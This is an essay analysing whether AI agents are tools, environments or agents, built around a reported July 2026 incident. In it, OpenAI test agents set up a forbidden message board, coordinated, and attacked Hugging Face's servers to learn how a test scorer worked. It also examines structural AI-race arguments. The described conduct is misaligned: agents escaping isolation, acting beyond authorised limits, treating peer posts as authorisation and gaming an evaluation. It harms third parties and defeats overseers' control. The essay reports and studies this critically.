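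Once lanes, shelves or web functions suit one kind of machine, developers have a reason to build more of that kind, and a rival with a different approach has to make its machines fit the existing surroundings or pay to build its own. Competition also motivates much of this rebuilding, since a warehouse owner or shopkeeper who does not prepare for the machines may lose business to one who does.

The Lawfare article says little about who decides to alter a shared place, a decision governments can influence. They often cannot foresee what an AI system will do, but a company that wants a lane or a change in the crossing rules has to ask them for it. A city can grant the lane for five years, charge the company for it, and count the people who stopped using the street before deciding whether to renew.

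## AI agents that acted on outside systems in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on computers that should have contained them, but about 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. Neither "tool" nor "environment" obviously describes such software, because a tool does nothing until someone uses it, and an environment shapes what people do without pursuing a goal.

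### What OpenAI and METR found

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, and many had tasks they could not solve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, so the agents were not supposed to discuss anything with each other. The main outside account of their behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and that about 1,200 of them used a message board that agents had set up without permission. By 13 July, they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there.

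| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using a message board |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, and its repairs erase the board |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new board |
| 11 July | Hundreds of agents join an attack on Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the agents that are still running |
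| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face had dealt with the intrusion before OpenAI knew it was responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

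METR concluded in August that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Many already had the test answers but believed, from reading a paper about ExploitGym, that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Agents also often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. These findings contradict much of an earlier report in Fortune (2026), which said in July that the models had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets and were not explicitly hacking the company.

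The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so they could have passed with the answers they had.

OpenAI still describes the search for solutions as a primary cause of the incident, and METR accepts that the two motives were often hard to separate. METR's figures on motive are also rough. Its three investigators had six days at OpenAI, relied on AI models to read most of the transcripts, and did not have time to check the models' classifications in detail. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that METR took no payment but agreed the scope of the inquiry with OpenAI, and that this scope excluded the company's safeguards. He attributes roughly 5 per cent of the agents' activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to an unreleased research model.

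Both reports describe the agents with verbs such as "believe" and "want". Whether these verbs are accurate or just convenient depends on what kind of thing the agents were.

### A tool that failed

The simplest description is that OpenAI's tool failed and OpenAI is answerable. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in her 2006 article *Computer systems* that computers are moral entities but not moral agents. She used the traditional account of action, in which an agent's mental states, including an intention to act, must cause outward behaviour that helps or harms someone. She accepted that a computer's internal states can cause behaviour that harms people, but denied that these are mental states or that a computer can form an intention arising from freedom.

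She argued that designer, artifact and user all contribute to what a computer system does, so she did not conclude that computers are neutral. The designer builds the system to respond to inputs in certain ways, and the user puts it to work. In one of her examples, a landmine kills a child years after a battle. Neither the designer nor the soldiers meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded.

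Another of her examples resembles the events of July. She imagined a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them and learns to do this more efficiently, until neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. She argued that even then the program "does not act alone", and that the designer's and user's ignorance shows only that they were taking a risk.

This explains much of what happened in July. OpenAI chose the test, ran it with fewer safeguards than it gives its customers, and had trained the research model in a way that rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI estimates that its existing monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these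 tests.

Some philosophers fear a "responsibility gap". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, Andreas Matthias argues that the less people can control a machine, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for what it does. The gap is narrow in this case. OpenAI could not have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular, but about six weeks earlier some of its staff had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, and the company could have stopped the tests.

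Johnson's description fits the agents' dealings with one another less well. She wrote that when machines exchange inputs, people have designed them to do so and put them in place for their own purposes. OpenAI wanted these agents kept apart. It believes they began communicating because it had trained models to cooperate on other tasks, so its choices were still a cause, and Johnson's conclusion about responsibility still holds. But all the agents had the same designer and user, so those cannot explain why some joined the attack and others refused. Several agents read the board, called what they saw unethical and left it alone, which was not a malfunction in the way a landmine's failure to explode would be.

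Her argument also does not fully support her claim that computers can never be moral agents. She says we cannot know whether a computer's unpredictability resembles human freedom in the way that matters, which only gives us reason to doubt that computers can be moral agents.

### An actor among others

Bruno Latour extended David Bloor's symmetry between true and false beliefs to people and things. He counted anything that changes what happens as an actor, so he would not have begun by asking who the real agent was. In *Pandora's Hope* (1999), he argued that a person holding a gun is a new actor, different from the person or the gun alone, and that the shooting should be attributed to the combination. He therefore rejected both the slogan that people kill people and the reply that guns do.

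Latour's approach includes causes that an investigator looking for one culprit would miss. The message board had no intelligence, but hundreds of separate agents could hardly have coordinated an attack without it. The impossible tasks and the paper about the scorer also changed what the agents did. Listing these causes is useful because someone could have intervened at each one.

But symmetry makes it hard to say how the message board differed from the agents that wrote on it. Both changed what happened. The agents may not have been moral agents, but they compared plans, gave reasons and sometimes turned back, none of which a message board can do.

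Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, also think that agency emerges from social interaction, rather than being a property of an individual, and that it can vary with the observer and the legal setting. They warn that developers have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are agents, because blame can then shift from the company to opaque software. OpenAI's statement that its models took "dangerous actions that no human directed" is accurate but convenient for the company. However, OpenAI also wrote that the incident should never have occurred.

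Don Ihde's alterity relation is between a person and a device that the person deals with as if it were someone else. For most of that week no person was involved. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human to what other agents were doing. It found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone. Agents treated one another as others, asking for help, making offers and complaining about interference, but Ihde's scheme has no relation between two devices. The alterity relation fits the investigators better, since they had to keep track of characters with names the agents had chosen, such as LILY.

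### Agency without intelligence

Luciano Floridi offers a way to distinguish AI agents from their environment without attributing minds to them. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he argued that AI has separated the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent. Unlike a wave, which changes a beach but cannot learn to change it differently, a system trained by reinforcement learning can learn to act differently because training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Moritz College of Law's abstract for his later lecture, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, describes such systems as acting effectively without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning.

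OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the research model had reinforced attempts to look for hidden files and probe the limits of the test environment, and that these attempts became more common during the run. Training like this can produce a model that persistently cheats without anyone deciding that it should. Regulators can respond to this danger without first settling whether the model has a mind.

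Floridi also expected language models to connect separate AI systems into what he called "confederated AI". His example was people linking ChatGPT to a mathematics program. In July, the agents formed a confederation themselves, although their developer had tried to prevent it.

His account has more trouble explaining the mistake about the scorer. To explain why agents continued for days after they had the answers, we need to mention what they took the ExploitGym paper to mean. They combined what they had read with what they knew of their own position, drew a false conclusion, and organised a large amount of work around it. People also act on false beliefs, and we don't usually take that as evidence that they understand nothing.

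Floridi could reply that the models only processed the form of the text. In 2023 he could support this with their failures, such as ChatGPT's inability to name the only daughter of Laura's mother. Current models answer such questions easily, so his claim now depends mostly on what he thinks understanding requires. If it requires consciousness, he may well be right, but then knowing that an agent lacks understanding does very little to help us predict what it will do next.

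### Agents in their own right

The historian Yuval Noah Harari took the opposite view in his widely read book *Nexus* (2024), arguing that AI is an agent and not a tool because it can make decisions and produce new ideas by itself. He contrasted it with printing presses, which could not choose which books to print, and atomic bombs, which cannot choose their targets. One of his examples was a test in which GPT-4 got a human worker to solve an online puzzle for it by claiming to have poor eyesight, but researchers had guided GPT-4 through parts of the test. The attack on Hugging Face is much better evidence for his view, since nobody guided the agents towards it.

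Part of the disagreement is about the word "agent". Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, notes that AI researchers often call a system an agent without implying that it has subjective experience or moral responsibility, while philosophers usually mean more by the word. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, distinguish several kinds and levels of agency.

*Understanding Artificial Agency*, by the philosopher Leonard Dung (2025), goes further and replaces the yes-or-no question with a profile on five dimensions. Dung did not write about the July incident, but his dimensions can be applied to it.

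| Dung's dimension | Evidence of agency in July | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Agents pursued a passing score for days | Some drifted away from their own tasks |
| Autonomy | No person directed the attack | Many agents readily followed other agents' orders |
| Direct impact on the world | Agents ran code on another company's servers | They could affect only computers |
| Long-term planning | Agents ran joint projects and left notes for their successors | Many had no clear idea how the attack would help |
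| Acting for reasons | Agents wrote down reasons for and against joining | Written reasoning may not reveal what caused the behaviour |

On this evidence, the agents had substantial but uneven agency. This fits most of what Johnson says, because a system can plan and act for reasons without being morally responsible. A dog can deliberately steal food, but we hold the owner liable. A system can therefore be both an agent and a tool, contrary to Harari's sharp contrast between the two. OpenAI was using the agents as tools to measure its models' abilities, and it remained responsible for them even as they pursued aims of their own.

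Harari's description also makes an agent's decisions sound more independent of its situation than they were. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks the computers it runs on during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the company used the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT. This is OpenAI's own measurement, and it may not carry over to other situations. But if the rate of attacks depends this much on the model's setup, it is hard to call the model an independent decision-maker.

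### What Winner meant by "out of control"

Langdon Winner discussed the fear of runaway machines in *Autonomous Technology: Technics-out-of-Control as a Theme in Political Thought* (1977), three years before his essay on the Long Island bridges. He covered stories of machines that come to life and turn on their makers, but his main concern was large technical systems that nobody steers as a whole, even though people are in charge of every part. He argued that innovations pile up with consequences no one chose, and that people change their aims to suit the means they already have, a process he called "reverse adaptation".

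Winner's reading of *Frankenstein* shows the difference. The creature has aims of its own, but Winner traced the failure to Victor Frankenstein, who made something powerful and then fled from it without considering what place it would have in the world.

The July incident involved loss of control in both senses. The agents had goals, at least in the sense that goals explain what they did. The surrounding organisation also failed in the way Winner was interested in. One OpenAI team saw the message board in May, but the people who led the response to the July outage did not know of it or grasp its significance. They repaired the damage and restarted the tests.

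Something like reverse adaptation happened among the agents too. OpenAI found that some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting information and access that might be useful to the group. What began as a means of passing a test became what the agents worked for. Winner was writing about human institutions, so the comparison is an analogy.

The comparison is limited because the ExploitGym runs were easier to stop than Winner's systems. Those systems are difficult to switch off because whole societies depend on them, whereas OpenAI could halt the runs once it understood what was happening. Agents that kept a hospital or a power grid running would be much harder to stop.

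### The agents as one another's environment

The other agents were often the most important part of each agent's situation. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. One noted that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted permission with a six-minute deadline. It treated this as authorisation and went ahead.

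This looks structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, because the attack went ahead even though some agents refused to take part. The agent that set up the main board was probably replaceable too, since METR found that others had started a different board about five hours earlier. Testing one agent could easily have missed the danger, much as changing the feed for a few social media users doesn't show what happens when everyone's feed changes.

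Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples of such pressure mostly involve rivals, but these agents had little to fear from one another. They shared discoveries that did nothing for their own scores, and some agreed to risk failing their tasks so that the rest could learn how the scorer worked. METR saw almost no free-riding. An environment can therefore push its members towards harm through cooperation as well as competition, if each takes the others' conduct as a sign of what is acceptable.

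Most of the agents were also copies of one model, unlike states or companies. OpenAI can change nearly all of them at once by retraining that model, whereas no government can change how all its rivals think. The problem was therefore structural for any single agent but an ordinary design problem for OpenAI. This would be less true of a board shared by agents from several companies, because a developer could make its own agents more cautious but would have no control over the others.

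The categories of tool and environment are therefore compatible, since the same agents were tools for OpenAI and an environment for one another. But even together, the two categories do not explain why a particular agent refused, or why hundreds pursued a scorer that did not exist. To explain that, we need to refer to the agents' aims and reasons.

OpenAI's remedies address all of this. It is isolating and monitoring its test computers more strictly, as an engineer might with any dangerous equipment. It is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. Stricter isolation and monitoring may not be enough on their own. The repairs of early July removed the agents' message board but left their dispositions unchanged, and by 8 July the agents had built another.

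## Do structural AI risk claims depend on technological determinism?

The attack on Hugging Face went ahead even though some agents refused to join. Writers on structural risk expect something similar of companies and governments, because when one holds back, its rivals may carry on. Critics think this sounds like technological determinism. Whether they are right depends on the claim, since writing on structural risk includes both modest points about incentives and predictions that humanity will lose control of its future.

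### Who cites whom

Zwetsloot and Dafoe name no philosopher or historian of technology in the text of their article. They call A. J. P. Taylor's thesis about the railways "a prominent interpretation" of the origins of the First World War, without naming him. Short policy articles often leave such names out, and Dafoe knew the literature, since he had defended a kind of determinism in print four years earlier.

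Their article draws more on the study of war. One question they ask about any technology is whether it makes aggressors harder to distinguish from states that only want to defend themselves. The question comes from work on the security dilemma, in which a state arms to protect itself, its neighbour cannot be sure of that motive and arms too, and both end up less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis made the question central to that work in 1978, and Dafoe has cited him in later writing on AI governance.

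The article also faces the Collingridge dilemma, though it doesn't mention Collingridge. It urges governments to work on norms and institutions for AI now, "at a time of relative calm and stability". It acknowledges that the effects of technology are very hard to predict, but does not explain how early rules could allow for this uncertainty.

Whittlestone and a co-author take most of their clarifications from Zwetsloot and Dafoe. They add that the structural perspective is essentially the same idea as the AI researcher Andrew Critch's "robust agent-agnostic process", one that leads to much the same result whoever carries out each step. Langdon Winner described large technical systems in similar terms in 1977, but they do not mention him in their post.

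*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, calls AI races an "environmental" cause of danger and compares competition among developers to natural selection, much as Dafoe had done for competition among societies in 2015. Kyle Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024) places AI inside a larger sociotechnical system of the kind Thomas Hughes studied. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), whose authors include Dafoe, turns the test from the Lawfare article into a definition. It counts a harm as structural if neither changing one person's behaviour nor making one system safer would have prevented it. The paper then sets such harms aside because it is about technical remedies.

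The critics use the older debates more openly. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) cites Winner and Dafoe on determinism and revives Lynn White's image of the open door. Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) takes its main concept from Sheila Jasanoff, a leading scholar of science and technology studies. The sample is small, but it suggests that the philosophy of technology has reached AI governance largely through people who object to structural arguments, or at least to the more sweeping ones.

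### Four claims

At least four different claims appear in writing on structural risk, and each needs more determinism than the one above it in this table.

| Claim | What has to be true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoffs:** AI changes what people gain from risky choices, and so raises a risk | People respond to incentives | Behaviour stays the same when the incentives change |
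| **Replaceability:** one actor's restraint would not lower the risk | Others would do what that actor declined to do | The danger falls when one actor holds back |
| **Forced adoption:** competition will make everyone use the technology | Rivals can seriously harm those who refuse, and nobody can restrain the rivals | Actors under strong pressure refuse and survive |
| **Inevitability:** the outcome will happen whatever people do | No law, agreement or resistance can change it | People change it |

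The payoff claim needs only ordinary cause and effect. For instance, if AI gives large companies a bigger cost advantage over small ones, markets will tend towards monopoly unless something prevents it. Soft determinists would accept this, and so would most constructivists if it came with an explanation of who built the AI and who wrote the competition law.

The replaceability claim can hold without any new technology. A fisherman who stays in port to protect the stock may save very few fish if other boats catch them instead. The claim is only about how little one actor can do, so it leaves open what all the crews could agree to do together.

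The forced adoption claim is what Dafoe calls military-economic adaptationism. It is determinist in his sense, but it applies only while competition is strong. Of the four claims, only the inevitability claim requires hard determinism.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe make the payoff claim and assume the replaceability claim holds "in many situations". They come close to claiming that adoption is forced when they quote Bob Work on autonomous weapons, although Work's prediction depended on what adversaries did. They reject inevitability, since their main proposal, that companies and countries should change their behaviour together, would be pointless if nothing could alter the result.

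### Two developers

A simple game shows how the payoff claim can be true while the inevitability claim is false. Two AI developers, A and B, each choose to be careful or fast. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A is fast** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to be careful, A should be careful too, because 3 is more than 2. If A expects B to be fast, A should be fast, because 1 is more than 0. Both outcomes are stable, and A's choice depends on what A believes about B. Let q be the probability that B is careful. A's expected payoffs are:

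Careful: 3q

Fast: 2q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + q

Being careful is better when 3q > 1 + q, or when q is more than one half. Two developers who trust each other that much can therefore stay careful without a regulator.

Now suppose that an advance in AI makes it much more valuable to be first, so that a lone fast developer gets 5 instead of 2. If B is careful, A gains by being fast, because 5 is more than 3. If B is fast, A still does better by being fast. Speed is now a dominant strategy, meaning that it gives a better result whatever the other developer does. Both developers choose it and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by being careful. The technology changed one payoff, and this was enough to make two careful developers choose speed without either becoming greedier or more careless.

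A government can reverse the effect. If it imposes a penalty of 3 on any developer that is fast, a lone fast developer gets 2, and two fast developers get −2 each. Being careful is now dominant, since 3 is more than 2 and 0 is more than −2. Any penalty above 2 would work. With a penalty of 1.5, a lone fast developer would still get 3.5, which is more than the 3 it gets when both are careful, so it would have a reason to switch to being fast.

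The penalty also has to apply to both developers. If only A's government imposes it, A will be careful and get 0, while B will be fast and get 5. A's government may then come under pressure to repeal it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe see this difficulty in international politics, where no one has authority over all the competitors.

The game counts only the developers' payoffs, which may not reflect the risk to the public. If one fast developer is enough to cause a disaster, A's restraint achieves nothing while B is fast, but if each fast developer adds separately to the danger, it removes A's share even then. So the replaceability claim may be false even when every developer has an incentive to be fast.

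Economists have built more realistic models of this trade-off. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports on a working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn about firms racing to build AGI. The Harris School of Public Policy explains that a firm cannot spend the same resources on both speed and safety. The three researchers began by asking whether one firm or many would be better, and came to focus on how governments could change the firms' incentives. *International Races for Risky Technologies*, a 2022 draft about races between states, notes that scholars had long known that competition can encourage risk-taking but had not adequately studied when this effect is stronger or weaker. It suggests that the effect might depend, for example, on how sharply safety trades off against performance and how far ahead or behind each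 state is. Models of this kind treat the severity of a race as variable, which a hard technological determinist could not do.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, reject technological determinism, especially the idea that AI is an agent that decides its own future. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word does not mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and adopting them, and they expect adoption to take decades in many parts of the economy. Electric power took nearly 40 years to greatly improve factory productivity because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them.

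People can intervene at each of these steps. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that the social effects of a technology do not follow from its technical logic. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published a forecast of how AI would develop up to 2026. The guide calls his forecast eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about the social consequences, as Kokotajlo himself conceded. If technology determined its social effects, someone who predicted the technology so well should have predicted those effects better. One forecaster is little evidence, but his record supports the same conclusion as the stirrup example.

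Narayanan and Kapoor accept that competition can make companies neglect safety. They say this has been extremely common, and their examples include garment factories, meatpacking, mining, steamboats and early aviation. In each case companies could leave others to bear the consequences of poor safety, and the race ended once regulation shifted those consequences onto the companies, as the penalty does in the game above.

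They also think the market can sometimes reward caution without much regulation. Waymo had the strongest safety record of the main self-driving companies and became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, whose engineers had turned off the emergency brake, had to sell its self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use Uber to show that competition erodes safety, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor use it to show that careless companies fall behind. Both can be right, because the engineers felt competitive pressure before the crash and the market punished the company afterwards. But the punishment came too late to help the woman who died, and a society that relies on such punishment has to be able to survive the first accident.

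Regulation can also come late, as it did for steamboat boilers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that regulators were slow to respond to social media, partly because it is hard to prove that a feed caused a particular harm. TikTok put pressure on its competitors to fill more of their feeds with recommended content, and no threat comparable to losing a licence held them back.

They see no clear reason to expect a race between countries to neglect safety, since the accidents would happen mostly at home. They compare AI with nuclear power, for which there was no arms race, rather than with nuclear weapons. But they leave military AI out of their analysis because it raises different problems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is nuclear deterrence, so the two sides disagree less about races between states than their language suggests.

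The events of July 2026 are harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The guide says that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, and concludes that we need not worry so much about the speed of development. But the attack on Hugging Face, another company, came from a test inside OpenAI and was carried out mostly by an unreleased model. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that running agents on computers with a route to the internet is already a kind of deployment. That would save the principle, but it would also mean that governments have to pay attention to what happens inside AI laboratories.

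*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that their conclusion does not follow from slow adoption, because a technology could spread gradually at first and still turn out to be unlike any earlier one. This is a fair logical point, but the author goes on to argue that the West must not slow its defensive work while adversaries speed up their offensive work. Someone who thinks AI is exceptional may therefore end up recommending a race, which is one reason to treat how powerful AI will be and whether anyone can steer it as separate questions.

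### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a much more ambitious structural claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They observe that states and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI comes to do most of this work better and more cheaply, institutions will depend less on people and have less reason to serve them. Losses in one area can cause losses in another. People who earn less have less influence over politics, for example, and governments that listen to them less will do less to protect their incomes. This can happen without any AI system rebelling or anyone intending it.

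Jedlička argues that this account and similar ones are still technologically deterministic, even though they discuss politics, economics and culture at length. They include feedback that worsens the danger but leave out feedback that would slow it. In particular, they show people drifting towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. He thinks history makes so little opposition unlikely. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on the use of AI in film and television. He adds that many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were.

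He also thinks countries are more likely to follow different paths than to share a single worldwide decline, because the European Union has stricter rules and a tradition of protecting workers, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies use AI.

His examples show that people will probably resist, but not that they will succeed. He concedes that the direct impact of the early machine-breaking was often short-lived. The writers won limits on AI in their contract, but they went on strike when studios could not make their programmes without them. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of influence. Resistance may therefore work while employers and governments still need people, but fail if it comes after AI has replaced them. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that a state with AI-enhanced security forces could contain a revolt.

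This does not make the decline inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to measure and protect human influence, so they evidently think it is worth trying to prevent the decline. But their scenario depends on the forced-adoption claim holding in most countries and most areas of life for a long time. If a few governments reserved important decisions for people and still prospered, that would be good evidence against the claim.

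### Predictions that change the outcome

Some critics worry less about whether structural claims are true than about how they affect the people who hear them. Jedlička gives the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because customers believe a rumour that it is failing and withdraw their money. Talk of an inevitable AI race might bring one about in the same way.

Oldenburg and Papyshev look for technological determinism in three statements about AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that superintelligent AI will probably wipe out humanity. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the investor Marc Andreessen claims that technology and free markets will bring abundance. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) is concerned with the harm that AI already does to marginalised people. Oldenburg and Papyshev find that all three present the future as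 fixed unless society adopts their preferred solution, and argue that this narrows the range of policies governments will consider.

They draw on one text from each camp and acknowledge that they do not explain how these ideas reach policymakers. They also use "deterministic" very broadly. MIRI calls for an international "off switch", and DAIR wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems. Someone who says that a disaster will happen unless people prevent it is not claiming that prevention is impossible. The charge of determinism fits Andreessen better, because he treats attempts to change course as mistakes.

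The game with two developers helps show when such talk is dangerous. With the original payoffs, A is careful only if A thinks B is more likely than not to be careful. A consultant who persuades each developer that the other will certainly race can therefore start a race that neither wanted. Once the payoff for being first has risen to 5, both will be fast whatever they believe, so persuading them that the race is avoidable would not help unless somebody also changed the payoffs.

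A prediction can also defeat itself. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a point at which people's expectations of superhuman AI cause enough upheaval to redirect or stop its development. If warnings of disempowerment frightened voters into supporting strict laws, the warnings would turn out false because people had believed them.

Discover Magazine's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* recommends asking who calls a technology inevitable, and why. It points out that smartphones seemed a fixed part of teenage life until evidence of harm led school districts across the United States to ban them. The bans are a good example of both changing course and solving a structural problem. A teenager who gave up a phone alone could lose touch with friends, but a school can make everyone put their phones away at once. Dafoe replies to the general charge of determinism that people who underestimate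 competitive pressure will spend their effort where it makes no difference.

### The pauses of 2026

Several AI developers slowed down in 2026, at least for a while, despite strong reasons to move fast. In August, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September, after further incidents, it paused training and other work with its most capable models until it had better safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

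These decisions count against inevitability and against the simplest version of forced adoption, because OpenAI gave up a nearly ready product during an intense race. The cost was limited because it could still sell GPT-6 Astra, which it had begun to release only weeks before. OpenAI was also under investigation by then, with a US senator inquiring into the Hugging Face attack and the Federal Trade Commission examining the leading developers. If OpenAI held back partly because it feared what investigators would do, the pauses show that penalties work rather than that competition is weak.

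The evidence on replaceability differs by type of harm. OpenAI's pause lowered the risk of another accident like the one in July, because its agents could not break into anyone's systems while they were switched off. The pause did much less to slow the industry. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, both within days of the pause.

Anthropic had once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It changed that policy in February, and according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is unusually direct support for the payoff claim, since a company wrote into its policy that its caution would depend on its rivals' position. It is weaker support for forced adoption, because a company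 that found its promise too burdensome could give the same explanation, and outsiders can't easily tell the difference.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for the AI industry to slow down. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators and OpenAI promised to do the same, but neither company committed to slowing down alone.

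A structural account would predict this agreement, because a developer is at a disadvantage if it slows down alone. The agreement is weak evidence of the developers' intentions. Each developer does better if the other is careful, whether the payoff for being first is 2 or 5, so even one that meant to cheat would call for joint restraint. Accepting evaluators is a better sign, since a developer that planned to cheat would not want to be observed.

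The US government declined to impose a penalty. CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* that President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord on internal controls and outside auditors. His refusal is a decision that another president or Congress could reverse, though people who think the race is unstoppable may take it as proof. For now, the refusal supports the replaceability claim, because a cautious company has no assurance that its rivals will have to be cautious too.

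Zwetsloot and Dafoe listed what a working agreement would need: a shared definition of the problem, consensus on where to draw the lines, a way to monitor them, and a credible punishment for crossing them. The evaluators and auditors could provide some of the monitoring, but the accord includes no punishment. Countries have not settled even the definition. The United States and China agreed in late September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks by November. The US government calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".
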